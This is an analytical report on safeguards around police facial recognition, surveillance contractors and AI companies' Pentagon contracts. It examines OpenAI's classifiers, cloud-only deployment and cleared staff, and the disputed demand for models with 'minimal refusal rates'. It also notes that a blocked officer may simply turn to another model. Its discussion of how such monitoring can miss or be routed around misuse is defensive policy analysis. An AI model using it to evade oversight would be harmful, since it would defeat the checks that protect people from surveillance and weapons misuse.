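When the laboratory published its report in April 2023, Computer Weekly reported that both forces had reaffirmed their commitment to facial recognition, citing the "substantial improvement" in accuracy. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a university research centre, welcomed the independent testing that civil society groups had asked for, but said more work remained on fairness and accountability. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, objected to the technology itself as "suspicionless mass surveillance", an objection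 that applies whatever threshold the forces set.

The Metropolitan Police now uses a stricter threshold than the laboratory recommended. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) shows a setting of 0.64 at every deployment, although the test suggests this misses about a fifth of the wanted people who walk past. In January 2026 the force scanned about 307,000 faces at 21 deployments. The software produced 200 alerts, two of which the force confirmed as false, and officers made 112 arrests. False alerts were rare even though the watchlists held about 17,000 people, up from fewer than 10,000 at the time of the test.

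The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition software still makes some unequal errors. Between September 2024 and September 2025, it falsely alerted officers to ten people, eight of whom were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers arrested none of the ten and did not stop four of them. Deployments over the same period led to 962 arrests, and the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says that more than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls.

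The scanning has since grown. In two days over the August bank holiday weekend in 2026, the Met scanned about 293,000 faces at four sites around Notting Hill, nearly as many as in all of January. It had also tried a cheaper approach from October 2025 to March 2026, fixing cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London, instead of sending a van. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met said crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same months a year earlier, but without a similar area for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

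In June 2026 the Met announced fixed facial recognition cameras for the West End and Soho. Campaigners asked it to wait until Parliament had passed a law on the technology, but it went ahead with its plans, as IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation* (2026) reports. In October Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported that Oxford Street would get permanent cameras in December.

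Whether these figures are reassuring depends on what counts as harm. If the harm is a false alert, the harm per use is very small, and the police could scan many more people before the total became large. But if the harm is police checking the identity of people they don't suspect of anything, a more accurate camera does not reduce it, and the total rises with every face scanned.

The bias test gave the police a good reason to avoid low thresholds, but no one has identified a deployment that it stopped. Both forces were already using the technology, so the test did not prompt them to start. It probably made the programme easier to defend, because unequal error rates were one of the best-known objections. But the Met has justified the recent expansion mainly by citing arrests and lower crime, and it might have expanded without the test.

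### Whether people catch the software's errors

Many governments treat human review as the main protection against computer errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that call for such review, including laws, bills and guidance. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official sign off on each one. Others require that officials be free to overrule the computer. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the tool and also considers other information.

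Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people do this badly. They tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias), even after training and explicit instructions to check it. When they do overrule the software, it is often right. Explaining how the software reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. In an earlier study of facial recognition in London, police officers judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

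However, one evaluation found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that assesses families. Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the computer's also seems to help. In London the software has become much more accurate since the earlier study, so an officer who trusts every alert will now be wrong far less often. But officers may also find the rare false alert harder to catch, because they have little reason to expect one.

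Green argues that requiring human review legitimises flawed tools, because policymakers who doubt a tool can approve it on the assumption that somebody will correct its mistakes. His best example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that there is no reason to use the program if it isn't allowed to change any decision.

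The court made human review a condition of its approval, much as the Justice Department's lawyers did with medical monitoring at the CIA. This is good evidence that the safeguard mattered to the decision, though the court might have found another reason to allow the program. Green did not compare governments that require human review with those that do not, so his wider claim that these policies lead agencies to adopt bad tools is more an argument than a finding.

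Human review can also shift the blame for a mistake. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief said the technology had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation". The detective had been careless, but the department had also chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

Green thinks better reviewers would not solve this problem. If they caught every error, critics would find it harder to argue against using the tool at all. He proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies justify in writing why they need it, show evidence that any planned human review works, and obtain public approval. An agency would have to defend the surveillance itself before discussing how to supervise it.

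### Privacy engineers at Palantir

Companies that sell surveillance technology have their own safeguards. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, employs privacy and civil liberties engineers who build controls into its software. It has worked for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, since at least 2014. One of its tools, ELITE, helps ICE officers find people to deport by combining records from several sources and giving each person's likely address a confidence score.

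In March 2026 Courtney Bowman, who heads Palantir's privacy engineers, defended this work in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The letter said that protecting rights "requires engagement" with institutions whose work conflicts with some of those rights (Palantir, 2026). It described a permanent log of everything users do on the company's platforms, which investigators can use to find misuse. It also said that ICE uses ELITE to find specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges, and not to pick places where many potential detainees live.

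Other accounts contradict this. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites press reports and sworn testimony from officers indicating that ICE has also used ELITE to find "target rich" areas. The access log could expose an officer who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity, but it would do little to prevent searches for areas to raid, because an officer running one may be doing what the agency wants.

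A log is also useful only if the customer acts on it, and ICE's precautions appear weak. Its parent department decided that ELITE was not a "high impact" AI system, which exempted it from stricter risk management. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that new officers received the app before passing background checks, and that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment.

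Palantir's engineers may have prevented some harm. According to the letter, officers can see whether a court has blocked a person's deportation, which could stop some unlawful removals. The company also says that it regularly turns down work. But no public evidence shows that the privacy engineers have stopped any project for ICE, and Palantir's business with the agency has grown. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump’s Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* describes a $41 million contract in 2014 and a renewal worth about $90 million in 2022. In 2025 ICE agreed to pay $30 million more for "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements, according to NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025). Thirteen former employees, including one from the privacy team, signed a letter condemning the company's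 work for the administration.

Palantir has used its privacy work to reassure its staff as well as its critics. An internal explanation of the ICE contract, obtained by 404 Media, said that the company was promoting "efficiency, transparency, and accountability", and referred employees to earlier answers about privacy and civil liberties. Some remained unconvinced, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in December that staff were discussing whether to end the contract if ICE's use of the technology violated the company's principles. It is less clear that the controls influenced ICE. The department said it treated ELITE as low-impact because the tool only produces standardised addresses, a reason unrelated to Palantir's logs.

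EFF replied that the letter did not address the main concern. Many of the people ICE detained had no criminal record, and nearly one in five of its arrests were street arrests of Latin American people with no criminal history or deportation order. Palantir had also said in the letter that it was not helping to build a database of protesters and knew of no such effort. In October, *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors* (Chen, 2026) reported an allegation that ICE was using the company's software to compile files on protesters. If that is true, the engineers either did not know how their customer was using the product or could not prevent it.

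### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the maker of the Taser, took advice from an AI Ethics Board of a dozen outsiders, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In 2019 the company followed the board's recommendation not to put facial recognition in its body cameras. It also accepted the board's objection to a tool that collected data from social media, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. Axon may have had commercial reasons to agree, but it did not go ahead with either product.

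The board had less influence over a plan to mount Tasers on drones. After studying the idea for more than a year, it voted eight to four in May 2022 against even a limited trial with police. Later that month a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop the drones for schools and other places where mass shootings might happen, along with live-streaming surveillance cameras. The board had never considered that use. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, compared the drones to fire sprinklers, according to The Markup (2023).

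On 6 June nine of the 12 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had. Axon halted the project as the resignations became public (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). The resignations seem to have achieved what the vote had not, though many other people were criticising the plan that week. EFF (2022), one of whose lawyers had sat on the board, thanked the public as well as the members and called the plan thwarted "for now".

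The board's good reputation had been useful to Axon, so the members' public resignation probably hurt the company, but they could not use that form of pressure again. Axon did pause its drone plans, but the former members later published their reasons for opposing the drones and said the company was still pushing for such weapons. By September 2023, Axon had also bought a military drone maker, The Markup reported.

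### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's terms of service barred customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using the company's Azure cloud to store and analyse millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review, found evidence that supported the reports, and on 25 September said it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025).

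The rule therefore had an effect, but only after journalists had discovered the breach. The Associated Press had reported on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products in February, and employees had protested against it. Police arrested some protesters and Microsoft fired others, about a dozen people in all, according to The New Arab. A written ban on surveillance, like the clauses in OpenAI's military contract or Anthropic's red line, does little unless somebody can find out what the customer is doing.

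Microsoft's withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance. Within days of the *Guardian* report, Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the country where Microsoft stored it, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud service, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. According to Lawfare, Israeli officials told reporters that the unit had backed up the data before losing access and that its operations were unharmed. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and moving so much data must have caused the unit some difficulty. But if another supplier took over, Microsoft mainly ended its own part in the surveillance, just as the psychiatrists' refusal at Guantánamo left the work to psychologists.

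Microsoft did not cut off the Israeli military as a whole. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft, by its own account, still supplied the defence ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes.

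## Safeguards in AI companies' military contracts

Microsoft learned from journalists that a military customer was violating Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance. Some AI companies that sell to the US military have tried to avoid the same situation by using technical controls as well as written limits in their contracts. OpenAI has said the most about how this is supposed to work, although it has published only extracts from its contract.

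### What the 2025 agreements asked for

The US Defense Department's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps largely by itself. OpenAI had won its award a month earlier, for both office work and frontline warfighting, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The ceiling may be a poor guide to actual spending, since HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists a potential value of just under $2 million for OpenAI's award.

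In September 2026, The Intercept published details from over 400 pages of contract papers it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". The Pentagon also wanted the companies to provide training and forecast risks, so it was buying safety expertise from the start.

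The papers also mention refining models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this cast doubt on the companies' later statements that they would not allow their models to be used for autonomous weapons under any terms. Her suspicion is reasonable, but an autonomous system can also be an unarmed supply vehicle, and the government redacted much of the detail that would show what the companies built.

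### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, reports that he also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) interprets this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

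xAI accepted the standard for classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the department declared it a risk to the supply chain. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported a week earlier that one person involved thought the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other companies. Hours after the declaration, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which the two sides had negotiated in a few days.

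OpenAI defended the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The company said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It listed three red lines: its models would not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons systems, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. To protect them, OpenAI would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety stack, keep staff with security clearances involved, and rely on the contract. The safety stack is OpenAI's name for the technical safeguards around a deployed model, including classifiers, which are programs that check how people use it.

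A red line is a public promise, but employees and customers can hold the company to it only if they find out about a breach, and a red line alone provides no way to detect one. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, an OpenAI spokesperson sent links to earlier public statements by the chief executive, Sam Altman.

### How the red lines compare with the contract

The published contract language first permits use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. It then sets limits that are narrower than the red lines.

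| OpenAI's red line | Limit in the contract extract of 28 February | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | The Constitution, surveillance statutes, an executive order and department directives |
| No directing of autonomous weapons systems | No "independently" directing them where human control is already required | Law, regulation and the department's own policy |
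| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions that already require a human's approval | The same law, regulation and policy |

OpenAI's red line on weapons, read literally, rules out any use of its models to direct an autonomous weapons system, but the contract prohibits this only where another rule already requires human control. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that the main policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has considerable freedom to decide what is appropriate. It can also rewrite many of its own rules, a weakness that Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* emphasises.

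OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models would have to meet the current standards even if the government later relaxed them. That would be a real restriction, but Tillipman found limited support for this reading in the published extract (*What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Washington Technology, 2026). The contract gives the date of the weapons directive, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. But the extract has no wording that clearly fixes the directive or the surveillance laws as they stood at signing.

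EFF asked what "unconstrained" monitoring meant in the surveillance clause and who would decide. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that US agencies can legally buy Americans' personal information from data brokers, and that using AI to analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* cites a 2021 report that analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought location data from American smartphones without a warrant. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to get such data from a phone company, but the agency decided that the ruling did not cover data it bought.

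The department could therefore consider a use lawful even if most people would call it mass surveillance, and the February wording gave OpenAI little basis for objecting. The CIA's clinicians worked under a similar arrangement. When they certified that a prisoner would not suffer severely, they were using government lawyers' definition of severe suffering.

Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. Washington Technology explains that OpenAI could not normally sue over a violation of someone else's constitutional rights, but it could treat the violation as a breach of its own contract.

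### What the other safeguards could detect and stop

**Cloud-only deployment.** The military uses OpenAI's models over a network and does not receive copies to install on drones or other "edge" devices. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need an installed copy. The company can refuse to supply one, so this safeguard doesn't depend on detecting misuse.

Software can choose a target without running on the weapon itself. Bloomberg Government points out that cloud networks can also run automated decision-making systems, although these are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. It also reports that one team's entry in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms already included OpenAI's models, which would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy. The work may not cross the company's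 red line, because a person would still give the orders, but the model would help control the drones without being installed on them.

As part of its safety stack, OpenAI says it can run and update classifiers and "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If a classifier recognises a forbidden request, the company can block it before the model answers. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because it can prevent a use, while a contract mostly provides remedies afterwards. In the abstract of another article, Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's technical control might constrain the military even more than the express limits Anthropic wanted.

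A classifier can check the request and the answer, but it may be unable to determine whether the government gathered the data lawfully or whether an officer will review the result. Under the February wording, those facts could decide whether a use was a breach. In early March, Fortune described the technical systems as ones OpenAI "plans to build", so the company was defending the deal by citing systems it had not finished.

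It is also unclear who would win if the safety stack blocked a lawful request. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack, while the contract says the department may use the system for all lawful purposes. The language that would settle this conflict is not public. Hegseth's order suggests the department would want the block removed. Tillipman quotes Altman telling employees that good models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The arrangement therefore seems to depend on the government's patience and on how good the alternatives are.

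**Cleared staff.** OpenAI promised to send engineers with security clearances to help the government, and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". People working alongside military users could notice a purpose that a classifier would miss. But OpenAI has not said how much these staff may see or whether they can stop a use. Presumably they would report a problem to the company, and secrecy rules would limit whom else they could tell. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The CIA's medical staff had more formal authority, since they could stop an interrogation on medical grounds.

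OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke it, though it does not expect that to happen. The company would first have to learn of the breach and be confident that its reading of the law would prevail. Tillipman objects that by then the harmful use would already have happened. In ordinary federal contracts, a company usually has to keep working during a dispute and can seek money later.

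OpenAI's deal may be an "other transaction", a type of agreement outside the main procurement rules. HigherGov lists the company's 2025 award as one, and The Intercept's papers treat the classified deployment as an expansion of that award. The law that usually governs contract disputes doesn't apply to other transactions, so OpenAI would have only the remedies it negotiated. Even a clear right to leave might not stop the military from using a company's model. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

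### The amendment of 2 March

The announcement provoked a backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. On 2 March Altman said OpenAI would amend the deal. Space War quoted him as writing, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday."

Under the new language, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second clause says the department understands this to prohibit deliberately tracking or monitoring them, including with commercially bought personal data. That directly answered Jain's point about data brokers. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement, but it did not publish a clause saying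 so. As of 3 March, the two sides had agreed to the new wording but not formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Tillipman had two main doubts about the amendment. Its opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", could mean that it prohibits only what the law, as the department interprets it, already prohibits. The word "intentionally" also narrows the ban. If the military searched a large body of data for another purpose and the model produced information about particular Americans, the department could say that it had not intended to watch them. Tech Policy Press raised the same question about incidental collection, which the published clauses leave open because they do not define domestic surveillance.

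The amendment still improved the contract. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said it was confident that mass surveillance of Americans "cannot happen" under the deal, but the published wording did not mention purchased data. Critics could point this out because the company had released part of the text. According to Tillipman, the change resulted from public pressure, not from a formal legal or governance review.

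### The papers released in September

The Intercept obtained contract papers that include an amended OpenAI document dated 27 February. Under this document, OpenAI will embed engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. It allows the engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations.

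OpenAI had publicly described its cleared staff as an additional assurance that nobody would cross its red lines, but in the released text, the engineers' job is to make the system useful. The American Psychological Association similarly asked its members to make interrogations both safe and effective. The conflict between the two roles may be milder at OpenAI, which also promised separate safety researchers, but the released text as reported doesn't describe what they would do.

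The February document has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The section could give OpenAI strong powers to monitor military use or describe the government's own supervision. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. But the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this isn't good evidence that they have weaker oversight.

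### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested phrase is "have minimal refusal rates", which appears in P00003, a version of OpenAI's contract that expanded the 2025 prototype deal. The phrase describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which are designed for national security. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that the company agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

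OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document seemed to be an earlier draft from the Defense Department, and that the department had removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. A department spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. His denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it would still be true if the phrase had been in a signed contract that was later replaced.

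At first, the Justice Department attorney who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the attorney said to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. Days later, the attorney said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without saying when. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, offered to explain the mix-up and then stopped replying. No corrected document seems to have become public.

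There is reason to doubt the official account, because The Intercept had asked only for final documents and none it received was marked as a draft. But government offices sometimes release the wrong papers, and more than one text may have carried the label P00003, so the signature of 6 February does not prove that OpenAI accepted the phrase. The amended contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading as the one that contained the phrase, but the government redacted all the text under that heading, so readers cannot check whether the phrase is still there.

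The phrase is also ambiguous. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". But the Pentagon may only have wanted a model that would help with routine military work. An officer arranging a shipment of ammunition, for example, needs a model that will discuss ammunition, and the public version of ChatGPT may be too cautious for that. A model that rarely refuses could still have separate classifiers checking its use. The contract papers do not specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept.

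By OpenAI's account, the episode is evidence of restraint because the company rejected a term its customer wanted. The department's request for fewer refusals also suggests that it expected them to interfere with its work.

### Google, xAI and the agreements of May 2026

Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for all lawful purposes. The reported terms are more permissive than OpenAI's. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) says Google will adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI claims full discretion over its own. If both descriptions are right, this is the largest known difference between the two deals, because the government can ask Google to loosen the technical control that might stop a use in time.

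Google's contract also says that its system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful decisions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for those purposes without appropriate human oversight.

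A company with a permissive contract may still refuse some work. In February Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports. This appears to be the contest that a team was entering with help from OpenAI's models. If so, Google turned down a project that OpenAI considered acceptable, even though OpenAI's contract seems to have stronger safeguards.

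xAI accepted all lawful uses, but little else about its terms is public. Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

On 1 May the War Department announced a larger set of agreements for its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All agreed to "lawful operational use". The expansion was smaller than the list suggests. SecurityWeek's *US Military Reaches Deals With 7 Tech Companies to Use Their AI* reports that OpenAI told reporters its entry referred to the deal it had already announced. Amazon and Microsoft had long worked with the military on classified systems, and some of the eight companies had not yet signed formal contracts.

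The known limits in these contracts mostly repeat rules the Pentagon already had to follow. In part of one agreement seen by The Washington Post, the Pentagon promises to follow an existing policy on human oversight of weapons and laws that protect Americans against "unlawful or unauthorized domestic surveillance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top AI companies agree to work with Pentagon on secret data* (2026). This does not rule out surveillance that the Pentagon considers lawful. Nvidia's deal requires that its models be used in ways consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law, according to a source cited in the Miami Herald's *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*.

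Human oversight also needs a definition. Axios reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to consider what an AI weapon is about to do. Otherwise, the group says, the operator may only be rubber-stamping the machine's choice. Five seconds is very little time to judge whether a target is a civilian, but none of the published contract language sets a minimum.

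The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that guardrails were "negotiable" and that companies had different views on them. But he said the guardrails had to fit the government's values and restrictions. His remark suggests that a company can get better terms if it has something the department badly wants.

### Whether the safeguards changed what the Pentagon could do

Because of OpenAI's safeguards, its models are not available for installation on weapons, and its contract now covers purchased data. If the company's account is accurate, the department's intelligence agencies also need a new agreement before using its services, and the department gave up its request for minimal refusals. These limits apply only to one supplier's models. There seems to be no public record of OpenAI's safety stack blocking a military request, or of its staff reporting one. The system may have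 deterred misuse, missed it, or dealt with it in secret.

The safeguards also helped the deal go ahead. OpenAI said it had earlier held back from classified work because it did not feel its safeguards were ready, and had since worked to make such a deployment possible. This is unusually direct evidence that safety work raised the chance of authorisation, a term in the total-harm formula, though the company itself made the decision. A responsible supplier should also wait until its product is safe enough to sell, which means that completing the safety work will always increase its sales.

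The effect on the Pentagon's decision was probably smaller. Claude was already running on its classified networks, and xAI had accepted the department's terms before OpenAI did. The department had ordered its staff to prefer models without usage restrictions and was not looking for safeguards to justify using AI, whereas government lawyers in the CIA's case relied on the doctors in approving the interrogations. But a senior official had conceded that replacing Claude would be hugely disruptive, so a second capable supplier made it easier for the department to drop Anthropic.

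The main audience for OpenAI's safeguards seems to have been its own employees, its customers and other AI companies. OpenAI asked the department to offer every company the same terms, and hoped its agreement would "help create a pathway for other labs". The department soon reached deals with several of them. The promises reported in those deals about human oversight and constitutional rights sound like OpenAI's, but Google didn't get the discretion over its safety settings that OpenAI has. That discretion was the safeguard most likely to stop a use. Amazon and Microsoft had done military work for years and would probably have signed without OpenAI's example.

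The department rejected Anthropic's limits because it saw them as a private company's veto over national security, yet it accepted a deal in which OpenAI says it can update and enforce its own technical limits. Tillipman thinks OpenAI's structure was acceptable because the government interprets the legal limits and is less likely to lose the system in the middle of an operation. If so, the department may have accepted the technical limits because it did not expect them to block anything important. Alternatively, it may have underestimated how much control it was giving away. The unpublished clauses on oversight and discretion would help to show which explanation is right.

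Even a safety stack that works as OpenAI describes would limit only what the military does with OpenAI's models. Michael told CNBC that after one partner did not want to work on the department's terms, "we went out and made sure that we had multiple different providers." *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August the department added both models to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. Much of that work is harmless, such as filling in travel forms. But on the classified networks too, if OpenAI's safeguards block an officer's request, the officer may be able to use another company's model.

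## What safety tests of AI models can show about military use

A supplier's safeguards can block requests that the supplier forbids, but it allows most military requests. An officer who asks a model to translate an intercepted phone call needs to know how often the model's translations are wrong, and the safety tests that AI companies publish seldom measure that.

### Two meanings of safety

Safety engineers, who work on things like aircraft and nuclear reactors, judge a system for one defined use. They describe what it will do and where, list the ways it could hurt someone, and compare how often it fails with a rate society has agreed to tolerate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the example of aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft rather than certifying vehicles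 in general.

AI companies mostly test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent, and whether it has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. They also test whether it misbehaves, for example by deceiving its users. These tests make sense for a product that millions of strangers can use, and a company can run them without knowing what any customer will do with the model.

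Suppose an army unit uses a model to translate intercepted calls and flag any that mention an attack. The model might refuse every request for nerve agent instructions, fail every test of its hacking ability and never deceive anyone, yet still mistranslate one call in twenty. It might also refuse to translate a call because the speakers mention a bomb. The unit would count that refusal as a failure, even if the model's developer counted it as a success.

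### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the unit decides to tolerate a serious mistake in no more than 1 call in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the approximation works well when p is small. After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound is 1 in 100. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if the model fails once. A shorter test can easily mislead, because a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through 500 trials without a failure about 61% of the time.

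Engineers often express tolerable failure rates as safety integrity levels, which Khlaaf and Myers West use as an example of a real threshold. The last column shows the 3/n rule applied to each level.

| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

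Whether one serious mistake per 1,000 calls is good enough depends on how much the unit uses the model. If the unit uses it to translate 50,000 calls, it should expect about 50 serious mistakes, and the harm they do will depend on whether officers check a flagged call before acting on it.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tester takes 3,000 recordings from only 30 speakers, and the model either handles a speaker's accent or doesn't. The test then contains about as much information as 30 trials, and the upper bound is close to 1 in 10. Testing on clear studio recordings would also provide little evidence of how well the model handles a frightened man on a bad line.

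War makes representative trials especially hard to arrange. An enemy who learns that software is searching for certain words will use different ones, so the failure rate can rise after the test. Retraining the model or updating its safeguards also produces a somewhat different system, and the tester ran the 3,000 failure-free trials on the old one. She could skip some retesting if she could show that the change did not affect translation, but this is difficult with a large neural network.

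Running 3,000 trials on a language model costs little compared with finding 3,000 realistic calls and people who can establish the right answer for each.

A low failure rate at one task may also be a poor guide to how often the whole operation fails, because errors build up when one system's output feeds another. If software translates a call, identifies the speaker and locates him, and each step is independently right 95% of the time, all three will be right only about 86% of the time.

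### Whether AI companies have weakened the standard

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with weaker ones, which makes military adoption easier. Khlaaf is the former OpenAI safety engineer who criticised the Pentagon's request for minimal refusal rates.

Their argument begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later developed some of the first methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought experts should estimate how likely and how serious a harm was, and that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life.

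No public body has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies have set their own, citing a race with China and speculative threats to human survival to justify fast adoption. They also accuse the companies of using the engineers' terms but changing their meaning.

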